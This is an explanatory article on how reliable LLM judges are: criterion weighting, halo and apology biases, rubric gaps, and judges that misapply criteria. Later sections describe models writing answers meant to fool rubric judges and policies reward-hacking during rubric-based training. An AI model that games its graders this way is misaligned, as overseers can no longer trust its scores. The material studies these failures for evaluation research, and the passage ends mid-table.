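Averaging has a larger effect. If real differences between the models account for only 10% of the variance in single verdicts and the rest is random, averaging 500 verdicts per model cuts the random part from 90% of the original variance to 0.18%. Real differences then account for about 98% of the variance in the averages, so a ranking can be accurate even if most single verdicts are noisy. But averaging doesn't remove a preference that helps the same model on every question. If a judge favours answers with headings, a model that always uses them gains on all 500 questions, and its rating looks just as precise.

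The 99.8% is also less impressive than it seems. One of the study's model sets has 12 members, including the baseline. If the regression used one rating per model, five columns of random numbers would explain nearly half of the variance by chance. The version with squares and products has 20 terms and a constant, so it could fit any 12 ratings perfectly.

### What the unexplained variance might be

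A low R² shows that something other than a fixed weighting of the criterion scores affected the verdicts. This could be a hidden standard, but there are more ordinary explanations.

Lost data accounts for very little of DeepSeek's result. When the software couldn't extract a score from a judge's reply, it recorded a tie. Without reasoning, this happened to 13.5% of DeepSeek's criterion scores in one comparison and 16.7% in the other, against 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. If the ties replaced real scores at random and the verdicts stayed the same, they would lower R² by roughly the same proportion, for instance from 0.110 to 0.095.

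Rounding verdicts to whole numbers on the five-point scale also adds some error, typically a variance of about 1/12, which is 8% of the total if the verdicts have a variance of 1. This could be a sizeable part of GPT-4o-mini's 26%, though again not of DeepSeek's 90%.

A judge could also get a lower R² by following the prompt's instruction to reweight the criteria for each question. Suppose a judge bases its verdict on correctness alone for half of the questions and on style alone for the other half. If the two scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best single set of weights explains only 50% of the variance in its verdicts, even though every verdict follows the rubric exactly.

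This explanation conflicts with the other main finding. If correctness and style correlate at 0.93, the same judge would have only 3.5% of its variance unexplained, because whichever criterion it used would give nearly the same answer. Any reasonable weighting of such similar criteria should predict the verdict well. So either DeepSeek's verdicts varied separately from all five scores, or the 0.93 describes something other than single judgements. For example, correlations between models' average scores could be that high even if the criteria often diverged on individual questions.

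That leaves random variation and a standard outside the rubric. Running each judgement several times would help to separate them, since only noise changes from run to run. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this for essay marking with 12 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. On 977 Brazilian school essays, variation between repeated runs made up 7.8% of the total variance, while a judge's stable reactions to particular essays, beyond its general harshness, made up 14.3%. The judges' individual standards therefore mattered more than noise in that setting, but the same may not have been true of DeepSeek on Arena-Hard Auto.

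*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) goes further and treats all the unexplained variance as implicit bias. It repeats the 2025 figures, so it doesn't show whether newer judges do better. It also reports the square root of 1 − R² as the fraction of variance left unexplained, when the correct fraction is 1 − R² itself. For GPT-4o-mini, it therefore gives 51% instead of 26%.

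### Halo effects and answers that are good throughout

The criteria could also be correlated without any fault in the judges. The 12-model set contains both GPT-4 and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. An answer from the tiny model is likely to be wrong, incomplete and badly written, so even a careful judge would give it low scores on several criteria. The rubric also linked correctness with conciseness, because its instructions to judges for each criterion included a note that short answers typically score higher.

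To detect a halo effect, a researcher has to remove what the criteria really have in common. Sunkavalli estimated each score from the essay's overall level, the judge's harshness and the criterion's difficulty, then correlated the differences between the actual and estimated scores. These differences correlate if a judge's marks for grammar and argument are both unexpectedly high on the same essays.

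The planned comparison suggested that the LLMs had at least as much halo as trained human markers, but it used Brazilian essays for the LLMs and American essays for the people. When Sunkavalli scored the same American essays with both, the result reversed:

| Essay set | LLM judges, range (median) | Two human markers |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 (0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 (0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

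He treats the question as unresolved because he ran this check only after seeing the first result and the values depend heavily on the statistical model. Still, the check gives reason not to treat 0.93 as a defect found only in LLMs. Asking for each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the median halo in six cheaper judges, from 0.31 to 0.16.

Scoring each criterion in a separate request helped less on Arena-Hard Auto, where Feuer and colleagues found that it changed the absolute scores dramatically but left the ranking of models largely the same. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which tested judges including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, nevertheless uses one criterion per request in its main runs to avoid halo effects.

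### The judge's own idea of quality

A judge that doesn't get its standard from the rubric may rely on what it learned in training. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Evaluator* by giving judges increasingly detailed instructions. The eight datasets had human ratings on 34 criteria, such as fluency, relevance and logical correctness. One prompt asked only for a quality score, another named the criterion, and the most detailed defined the criterion and described each score.

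For comparison, they also scored the answers by perplexity, which involves no grading instructions at all. A language model gives every token of a text a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) ÷ N)

If every token has a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, and if every token has a probability of 1/2, it is 2. Text that resembles what the model learned in training usually has a low perplexity. These are the average correlations with the human ratings:

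| Judge | Perplexity | "Rate the quality" | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion helped GPT-4 Turbo noticeably, but defining it added almost nothing. For Mistral, perplexity matched human ratings better than any prompt did. The same was true of Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade with rubrics, which scored 0.333 with perplexity and 0.266 with the rubric. Perplexity did best on criteria about the text itself, averaging 0.51 against 0.44 for prompting.

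The correlation of 1.000 between perplexity and human ratings for harmlessness is suspect. Perplexity varies continuously and human ratings don't, so a perfect correlation would be very unlikely unless the calculation used only a handful of answers.

These results don't prove that judges ignore rubrics, because a definition of "fluency" adds nothing if the model already understands the word as the rubric's writer does. Rubrics helped more when the criterion was unusual. On a set of stories rated for qualities such as relatedness, the average correlation rose from 0.193 with the general prompt to 0.273 with the criterion's name and 0.340 with the full rubric.

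A stronger test uses a definition that differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. The toxicity experiments by Casanova and colleagues, in which the wrong definition changed how often models applied the label, come close to this. On comments from Fox News, accuracy ranged from 61.6% with a broad definition from online gaming to 78.4% with a definition of hate speech from a Twitter dataset. The choice of definition mattered more than the choice of model, which made a difference of about 5% on average. Yet most of the errors models made without a definition remained when they received the right one. The models seem to have adjusted how readily they used the label without fully replacing their own concept.

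Some models were easier to redirect, but redirecting them also introduced new errors. With the Twitter definition, Mistral Small corrected 73.7% of its earlier errors but got 21.0% of its earlier correct answers wrong. Because the prompts also named the concept, the experiments can't fully separate the effect of the word from that of its definition. Researchers could separate them by keeping the definition and replacing "toxic" with a meaningless name such as "category K".

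*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers in a rubric but kept the descriptions, so that, for example, 5 meant "incoherent" instead of "fully coherent". The study then converted the scores back to the original scale. A judge that used only the descriptions would give the same scores as before, apart from random variation, which the study estimated by running the original rubric twice. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, scores from the original and reversed rubrics agreed no better than scores from the two original runs, and no judge was fully immune to the reversal. People might also slip when 5 means "bad", but such slips would still show that the number, as well as the description, affects the score.

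### Position, length and self-preference

Researchers have also identified preferences that have little to do with any particular criterion, such as position bias, where a judge favours an answer because it comes first or second in the prompt. If a judge picks the first answer, and still picks the first after the two are swapped, its verdicts contradict each other. Averaging over both orders cancels the bias in a comparison, but doesn't reveal which answer is better.

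Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond any extra value in their content. Self-preference bias is a judge's preference for its own outputs or those of related models. Murugadoss and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that found self-preference, and they suggest that some agreement between judges and people may reflect the judge's preference for text like its training data. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, could link the two preferences, because a model's own writing is usually predictable to that model. But a strong model may also write better answers, so a test of self-preference needs an independent measure of quality.

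### An apology in front of an unsafe answer

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested several such preferences in LLM judges of safety. Chatbots often apologize when they refuse unsafe requests, so apologies are associated with safe answers but don't make an answer safe. In the study's example, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The altered answer begins with an apology and a refusal but then supplies the tweets.

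The study used 11 judges from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families, and 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts about subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. Besides adding apologies, the team added fake sources and a closing offer of further help, rephrased answers at greater length, and swapped the order of the two answers.

In one test, each judge compared an answer with an altered copy and could declare a tie. The score was the percentage of comparisons that the altered copy won minus the percentage it lost. When the alteration added an apology, the score was 97 for GPT-4 Turbo, 83 for GPT-4o and 46 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Command R Plus was nearly unaffected, at −2, and Command R preferred the version without the apology, at −49.

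The shift of up to 98% reported in the abstract comes from this test, which measures how consistently a judge prefers one answer, not how strongly. If two answers are otherwise identical, even a slight preference for the apology can decide every comparison. An answer with a disclaimer is also arguably slightly safer than the same answer without one, though it is hard to see how a disclaimer makes the ten tweets less misleading.

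The other test was closer to normal use. The judges compared answers from two different models, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured how much one model's win rate changed when they altered all of its answers. Adding apologies changed the win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and changing the position of the answers changed it by up to 29. Rephrasing the answers at greater length changed it by less than 2.5 points for every judge. Earlier studies had found a preference for long answers, but the longer answers in those studies could also contain more information. Adding fake sources never raised the win rate significantly and lowered it by up to 8 points for some models.

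A panel of judges with opposite biases reduced these effects. The best panel took a majority vote of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, but apologies and position still affected its verdicts. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact sizes of the effects may not apply to current models, but anyone who relies on a newer judge can repeat the method on it.

### Finding out what a judge responds to

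Controlled edits like these can show that a feature changes a judge's verdict, as a saliency map followed by an edited picture did for the horse classifier. However, someone has to suspect the feature first, and an edit may change more than intended. For instance, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had Command R write the longer versions, so Command R's judgements of them might reflect self-preference.

Regression can cover more features than editing answers can. A researcher measures many features of existing answers and looks for those that predict the verdict, as Corsi and colleagues did with 33 features of student essays. The same approach could extend the Arena-Hard Auto analysis. If, for example, the criterion scores give an R² of 0.40 and adding length raises it to 0.60, length explains a third of the variance that the scores leave unexplained. But the longer answers may have been better in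 some way that the scores missed, so a controlled edit is still needed to confirm that a feature affects the verdict.

The easiest way to find out what determined a verdict is to read the judge's explanation, but the same model writes that explanation, and it may not describe what determined the verdict. The Arena-Hard Auto results give some evidence on this, because the criterion scores and their justifications are the judge's stated reasons. DeepSeek's scores predicted only about 10% of the variance in its verdicts without written reasoning and 29% with it, while QwQ's R² rose from about 0.40 to 0.48. Written reasoning may therefore make verdicts more consistent with the stated reasons. Even a perfect R² wouldn't prove that the reasons were faithful, because one overall impression could produce both the scores and the verdict.

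In the toxicity study, a model's explanation of the concept helped to predict how accurately it would label a dataset. The correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.62 when the models also received a few labelled examples. An explanation is therefore useful for choosing a model, but it is much less reliable as an account of a single decision.

A better check would be for engineers to edit an answer, for example by adding an apology, and read the judge's explanation whenever the verdict changes. If the explanation is now that the answer is accurate, that can't be why the verdict changed, because the apology didn't affect accuracy.

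### Agreement with people

Most developers validate a judge by comparing its scores with human ones. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) did this for 11 models in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, using 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items in total. On graded scales, GPT-4o's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.50 with human scores. On tasks with categories, its average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.28.

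Agreement with people varied widely around the averages. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on one test of whether an answer follows instructions, but about −0.2 on three sets of safety ratings, where it agreed with people less often than chance would predict. Written reasoning, worked examples and reworded prompts did not systematically improve agreement. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend validating a judge on the task it will perform, because good results on one task are a poor guide to results on another.

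Every model also agreed more with non-experts than with experts on the graded tasks. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that this may be because non-experts and LLMs both rely on surface features. If so, a judge validated against crowd workers could score highly because it shares their weaknesses.

Correlation also ignores how harsh a judge is. On the Brazilian essays, all 12 of Sunkavalli's judges correlated with human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below. Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 would have lowered the average by 133 points on the same essays. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed by the human marks but failed under Nova Lite, a harsh judge. Correcting Nova Lite's average with 100 human-marked essays cut this share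 to 10%, but another 16% of all the essays then passed despite failing by the human marks. Averaging repeated runs made the scores more stable but did not make them match human marks.

A judge's agreement with human annotators also does not measure its resistance to artefacts. In the safety study, the judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs. Larger models agreed more often than smaller ones from the same family, but they were not consistently more robust to artefacts. Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions, because the annotators had trained with a detailed rubric and many examples that the judges did not receive.

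Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain why a judge can agree with people without being robust. If 80% of the safe answers in a validation set contain an apology, a judge that labels answers safe because they contain apologies will often agree with people. The set can distinguish this judge from one that recognises safety only if it includes many safe answers without apologies and unsafe answers with them, labelled by people who read beyond the first sentence.

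## The judge that passed an answer it had called a failure

The judges on Arena-Hard Auto often gave verdicts that their rubric could not explain. A judge can also follow its instructions so closely that it passes an answer it has just described as bad. In 2026, a researcher in an AI safety programme found an example while checking thirty cases by hand. A user had asked about X, and the model had discussed Y instead. Under its guidelines, the judge had to look for false claims about X. It wrote that the answer had failed to address X and so contained no claims about X to assess, then passed it.

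One author observed this during a study of something else, and thirty cases are too few to show how common the behaviour is. The author compares it to the legal distinction between the letter of a rule, which is what its words cover, and its spirit, which is what the people who wrote it wanted to achieve.

Whether the verdict was wrong depends on the intended concept. If the researchers wanted to measure how often a model invents facts about X, the judge was right to pass an answer that discusses only Y, since it invents none. The judge was wrong if they wanted to measure how often the model gives a useful answer, and a reader who sees only the pass rate may well assume that this is what it measures.

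### Does a literal judge give a lower bound?

The author argues that a judge who leans towards the letter misses failures, so the measured failure rate is a lower bound on the true one. A judge who leans towards the purpose would give an upper bound. Both claims can be checked against a simple identity:

measured failures = true failures − bad answers passed + good answers failed

Suppose 100 answers include 30 bad ones, of which 20 make false claims about X and 10 discuss only Y. A judge whose only rule is to fail false claims about X fails 20 answers. The measured failure rate is 20%, below the true 30% as the author predicts, because this rule passes the 10 answers that discuss only Y and never fails a good answer.

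Suppose the guidelines also require the judge to fail any answer that cites no source. The ten off-topic answers all cite one, but 15 of the good answers don't, because the user had asked for a single sentence. The judge now fails 35 answers, although only 30 should fail. If only ten good answers had lacked a source, the measured failure rate would have been correct at 30%, even though 20 of the 100 verdicts would have been wrong.

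*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case of both errors occurring together. A user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be after 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric required an answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. A rubric written by a model checked the calculation instead. With the model's rubric, the judge rejected an answer that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%. One of the two answers fails under either rubric, so the failure rate is the same, even though the judge gets both verdicts wrong with the model's rubric.

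The upper bound isn't guaranteed either, because a judge that considers a rule's purpose may excuse a violation that the rule's author meant to be disqualifying, and so report too few failures.

If an answer passes only when it meets every criterion, adding a criterion can turn passes into failures but not the reverse. As criteria are added, the measured failure rate will therefore rise or stay the same, and it may eventually stop being a lower bound on the true rate.

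### Requirements that the rubric leaves out

An answer can get the wrong mark because the rubric omits a requirement, the wording of a criterion lets a poor answer pass, or the judge misapplies a sound criterion. The off-topic answer passed because of the guidelines, which the judge applied correctly. A more accurate judge with the same guidelines would have given the same verdict.

Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, catalogued the ways in which rubrics themselves go wrong. Three experts criticised 85 rubrics, some written by people and others generated by models. GPT-5.2 proposed a first list of faults from their comments, and the experts revised it over four rounds until they found nothing new. The final list has eight faults. When three annotators applied it independently, pairs of them agreed 87% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.64. These are the results for four of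 the faults:

| Fault | Human-written rubrics | Generated rubrics | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing criteria: nothing covers an expected requirement | 47.4% | 36.7% | 0.69 |
| Hackable: a poor answer can easily get top marks | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.74 |
| Misaligned or rigid: wrong objective, or needlessly strict | 63.2% | 20.0% | 0.57 |
| Subjective: words such as "clear" with nothing to anchor them | 52.6% | 86.7% | 0.59 |

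The percentages would fit samples as small as 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics, so the difference in missing criteria could easily be chance. The difference in rigidity is larger, and it matters for the supposed lower bound because needlessly strict rules fail good answers. A judge who applies human-written rubrics exactly as written may well over-count failures. But the annotators agreed less about rigidity than about most other faults, because they had different ideas of how strict is too strict.

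A rubric can also include a requirement but give it so little weight that it barely affects the score. A later version of the taxonomy adds this as a ninth fault and illustrates it with a memo on whether to freeze a project. The rubric gives five points each for the filename, one statistic and clear headings, but only one point for the right recommendation, so a memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 15 out of 16. Of the 48 human-written rubrics that the researchers could assess, ten tended to give more weight to criteria that a panel considered less necessary.

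*RubricBench* estimates how much a better rubric can improve a judge's verdicts. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human preference and a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no checks. Experts wrote the rubrics from the user's request alone. Judges then chose the better answer with no rubric, with one they had written themselves, or with the experts' rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Experts' rubric |
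|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Guessing would score 50%. The scores are low partly because the team kept pairs with complicated requests, flawed reasoning or a worse answer that looked better. The improvement from the experts' rubric is still striking, because the judge and the pairs stayed the same.

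Zhang and colleagues compared rubrics generated by five methods with the experts' rubrics. The generated rubrics covered only 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing the experts had written. These superfluous criteria may also have misled the judges, so omissions may not account for the whole gap. The clearest sign of an omission is in the safety questions, where accuracy was 25% to 39% with generated rubrics, well below chance, and 89% to 95% with the experts' rubrics. The experts had written down when a model should refuse. Without such a criterion, a judge can prefer an answer that complies with a dangerous request because it seems more helpful.

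### Criteria that a poor answer can meet

A rubric may cover the right subject and still be easy to satisfy. *RIFT* describes a rubric for a recommendation request that gives five points for listing at least ten advantages and five for at least ten disadvantages. An answer with twenty irrelevant items would earn full marks. The rule about false claims has a similar weakness, because an answer can satisfy it by making no claims.

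A weak criterion does little harm if another one catches the bad answer. If the rubric had also required the answer to address X, the answer about Y would have failed, even with the rule on false claims unchanged. *RIFT* therefore defines "hackable" for the rubric as a whole rather than for individual criteria. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies the taxonomy to medical benchmarks, keeps that distinction.

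*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily rubrics can be satisfied in this way. One model reads a criterion and writes an answer designed to score highly while violating its intent. A judge scores the answer, and another model, which sees neither the score nor the strategy, checks whether the answer violates the intent. The verified fool rate is the share of attempts that score highly and are confirmed to violate the intent. It was 46.4% before any repair.

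This figure describes answers written to deceive, so it doesn't show how often ordinary answers benefit from loose wording. Models also played all three roles, and a verifier that misapplied a criterion would distort the rate. The study's comparison of six rubric sources is still informative. The rubrics that produced the most agreement between judges came from a different source than the ones that were hardest to fool, which is possible because judges can agree perfectly on a rule that a bad answer meets.

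LLMs seem to be poor at spotting this fault in advance. When Qi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label 50 rubrics using their taxonomy, it did well on subjective wording (F1 0.86) but correctly identified none of the hackable rubrics (F1 0), though there were probably only a handful.

### Sound criteria that judges misapply

In another *RubricBench* example, a user wanted code for spacing planets in a game, and the experts' rubric required a complete replacement for one function. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement, then chose it anyway because it diagnosed the problem better. Unlike in the off-topic case, the rubric covered the failure, but the judge gave more weight to its own standard of quality. Zhang and colleagues found several errors of this kind, which may be one reason why accuracy stayed near 85% even with good rubrics.

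To measure such errors, researchers give a judge one answer and one criterion and ask whether the answer meets the criterion. They usually report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. A judge that marked everything as met would score 50%, even if the answers met 90% of the criteria.

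In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on their easy set and 56.0% on their hard one, barely better than guessing. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%. GPT-4o's 44% error rate on the hard set doesn't apply to everyday use because of how the team selected the cases. They had four LLMs judge every criterion and discarded those on which the LLMs agreed at once. The hard set contains only cases on which the four still disagreed after a second look.

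The labels in the hard set are uncertain too. Two more LLMs, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, labelled the disputed cases, and the team kept only those on which they agreed. On a separate set of disputed cases, this procedure matched human labels 85.4% of the time. A judge that always agreed with people might therefore score only about 85% on the hard set. o3, which helped produce the labels, scored highest, at 84.8%.

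*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems. People labelled all 2,458 cases in its benchmark, RuVerBench, and the team removed criteria that were ambiguous, subjective or impossible to check. This makes it a fairer test of how judges handle sound criteria. The material is long, with research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and records of coding agents at work averaging 49,400. The table gives balanced error rates, which are 100% minus balanced accuracy.

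| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.3% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.9% | 28.4% |
| Human annotators, on average | 5.5% | 9.5% |

The best LLM judges were about as accurate as the human labellers. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because the final labels came from settling disagreements between their original labels.

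Peng and colleagues describe two main kinds of error. Judges accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, or they added conditions that the criterion didn't contain. In one example, a hidden instruction told an assistant never to reveal secrets or mention the rule. The assistant refused to show a password-like key but quoted the rule as its reason. The judge was asked whether the assistant had avoided quoting its hidden instructions, and it answered yes because the assistant had kept the key secret.

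The direction of the errors depended on the judge and the material. GPT-5.4 was too strict on coding records, where it often treated optional steps as compulsory, and too lenient on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 did the opposite. So a developer can't assume that a given judge always under-counts or always over-counts failures.

Small error rates also compound when an answer must meet every criterion to pass. Suppose a judge is right about each of five criteria 90% of the time and its errors are independent. A good answer passes with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. An answer that violates one criterion passes with probability 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 7%. If 70 of 100 answers are good and the other 30 each violate one criterion, the judge will report about 57 failures instead of 30. Rubrics that add up points are less sensitive to a single mistake.

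The choice of judge can therefore change a model's score. Pan and colleagues had three judges check the same model's answers against the same lists of criteria. The model scored 55% with GPT-5.1 as the judge and 80% with GPT-4o. When the judges considered one criterion at a time and wrote out their reasoning, the scores ranged only from 62% to 74%.

### Repairing the rules

The obvious response to the off-topic answer is to add a rule, and *RubricBench* supports this if the rule is good. With two of the experts' criteria per question, Gemini 3 Flash chose the better answer 75.4% of the time, and with eight, 85.3%. Generating more rubrics did not help GPT-4o-mini, which scored 48.0% with four and 46.8% with 32. In essay marking, longer rubrics often made little difference, perhaps because they described the same qualities at greater length, whereas each of the experts' criteria added a requirement.

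Adding rules can also make a judge less accurate if it checks them all at once. In Pan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82.2% when it checked criteria one at a time and 70.4% when it checked a whole list together. On RuVerBench's coding records, every judge tested became less accurate when one request contained four or five criteria. Separate requests avoid this loss but cost more.

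The researcher who reported the off-topic answer doubts that anyone can list every case in advance. Shreya Shankar and colleagues gave a reason for that doubt in a 2024 study of people building LLM judges. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes what they think the criteria should be. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. Some criteria occur to people only after they see a particular kind of bad answer. For example, an answer about the wrong subject might prompt a rule about relevance.

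Criteria drift is a reason to write rubrics while looking at real answers. Zhang and colleagues deliberately prevented this, with good reason, because someone who has seen the answers may write rules that favour the one they already like. One compromise is to revise the rubric on one batch of answers and use the final version to grade another. Anyone who revises the rubric during grading has to regrade the earlier answers so that the same standard applies to all of them.

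Roy and colleagues propose treating a rubric as a measurement specification. In their notation, a judge J with a rubric r gives an answer x to a prompt p the score

M(p, x) = J(p, x; r)

Changing the rubric r makes M a different measuring instrument, even though the model is the same. They therefore test the judge and rubric together on four counts: whether the criteria are well formed, whether scores are consistent, whether the rubric helps to predict human preferences, and how easily answers can exploit it. None of the six rubric sources was best on all four.

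The method then repairs the criteria that did badly by giving a model examples of wrong verdicts and having it propose edits, such as a cap on the score, a clause on what not to reward, or a condition on when the criterion applies. It keeps an edit only if the edit lowers the fool rate on separate examples without reducing agreement between judges by more than a set amount. The fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) fell only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519.

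A condition like this could handle the off-topic answer. The rule on false claims would apply only to answers that make a claim about X, and the judge would mark the others "not applicable" instead of "pass". In the example of 100 answers, there would be 20 failures, 70 passes and 10 answers marked "not applicable".

However, more than a third of the attacks still worked after the repairs. Another repair uses human preferences to choose criteria. It keeps a criterion only if the answer people preferred usually scores higher on it, which raised the judges' accuracy at predicting preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%. If annotators had preferred answers for their length or for mentioning goblins, this repair would keep criteria that reward those features.

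*When Rubrics Backfire* reports that natural-looking edits to a rubric lowered judges' accuracy by up to 27.9% in the area where developers meant to use them, but preserved their benchmark performance, so ordinary checks can miss the harm. Models trained further on these judges' preferences acquired the same bias.

### How much discretion to give the judge

If rules will always have gaps, a developer could tell the judge to consider the purpose of the rules. The judge in the off-topic case had already recognised the problem, so permission to act on it might have been enough for the judge to fail the answer.

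Peng and colleagues tested two prompts that modestly changed how much discretion six judges had, using a fifth of their benchmark. They told the judges to accept equivalent wording in one prompt, and to require that each requirement be met explicitly and completely in the other. On coding records, the flexible prompt lowered the balanced accuracy of five judges by between 2.5 and 8.1 points and raised the sixth's by 1.8. The strict prompt lowered it for three judges, by up to 9.2 points, and raised it for the other three, by up to 11.8. On research reports, most changes were smaller, and neither prompt helped consistently.

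These results don't settle the matter, since accepting a synonym is a much smaller step than overruling a criterion because it misses the point. The benchmark also contains only clear criteria, and discretion should be most useful when a criterion is unclear or incomplete. The results do suggest that a single instruction to be flexible or strict won't suit every judge.

The planet example shows the risk of going further. The judge waived a requirement that the experts considered essential, though nobody had given it that discretion. It interprets a rule's purpose based on its training, and the toxicity experiments showed that a model's own concept can differ from the one in its instructions and be hard to replace.

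Judges may also disagree more without a written rubric. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) had two successive models from one family grade the severity of the same 171 test items without one. Their kappa was 0.177, only a little better than chance. Two graders from different families who used a written rubric reached 0.662. Because the pairs of graders differed, the rubric may not explain the whole improvement, though one would expect models from the same family to agree more.

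The case for literal judging is that people can predict and check it. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini judged fixed criteria eight times, and its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of them. A consistent judge can still be wrong, since it could pass the same off-topic answer all eight times. But when a literal judge gives a bad verdict, a reviewer can compare it with the rule and see whether the rule or the judge was at fault. The researcher could find the gap in the guidelines because the judge had followed them and explained its verdict. A judge with more discretion might have failed the answer, which would have been better for someone who wanted useful answers, but the gap would have stayed hidden until that discretion led to a wrong verdict in another case.

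A developer could keep most of both advantages by separating the two tasks. The judge would apply the criteria literally to produce the score, and use a separate field to report any serious problem the criteria don't cover. The off-topic answer would then pass with a note that it had not addressed the question. People could read the notes and decide whether to change the rubric, and the number of notes would roughly indicate how much the rubric missed. This would still depend on the judge detecting the problem and somebody reading the note.

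Literal judging is harder to defend when the score is used as a training reward. An ordinary answer meets a loosely worded criterion only by accident, but reinforcement learning makes answers that meet it more common whenever they earn a higher reward.

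## Medical answers trained against a rubric

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, an LLM judge scores each answer against a rubric, and the score is the reward. Developers use this method for questions that no program can mark, such as those asking for medical advice. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions to see how the method fails. The judge sometimes credited answers with meeting criteria they had not met. Answers could also get worse while meeting more of the criteria.

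### From verdicts to a reward

Every question has its own rubric, and each criterion has a weight, which is positive for desirable features and negative for undesirable ones. The judge decides whether each feature is present. Ignoring minus signs, the reward is

(weights of desirable features present + weights of undesirable features absent) ÷ sum of all weights

Suppose a parent asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Here is an invented rubric with three criteria, applied to a short answer and a long one:

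| Criterion | Weight | Short answer earns | Long answer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the usual age as 1 to 4 years | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Advises the parent to see a doctor | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Describes treatments nobody asked about | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward | | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7 | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 |

The long answer gets the higher reward despite the penalty. The policy generates 16 answers to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Training would therefore favour the long answer here.

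Mahmoud and colleagues took their rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-generated rubrics. All the weights in their data were positive, so a rubric could discourage a fault only by rewarding its absence, as in "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria." Their main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. One set of runs used 12,519 medical questions and the other used 19,806 science questions.

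In each subject, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's therefore comes from the judges. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

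### Credit for criteria the answers did not meet

Every 25 training steps, the team tested the policy on 300 questions and looked for newly credited criteria, which the training judge marked as met now but not at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of these that the panel unanimously rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

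If the policy gains credit for 100 equally weighted criteria and all three panel models reject 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
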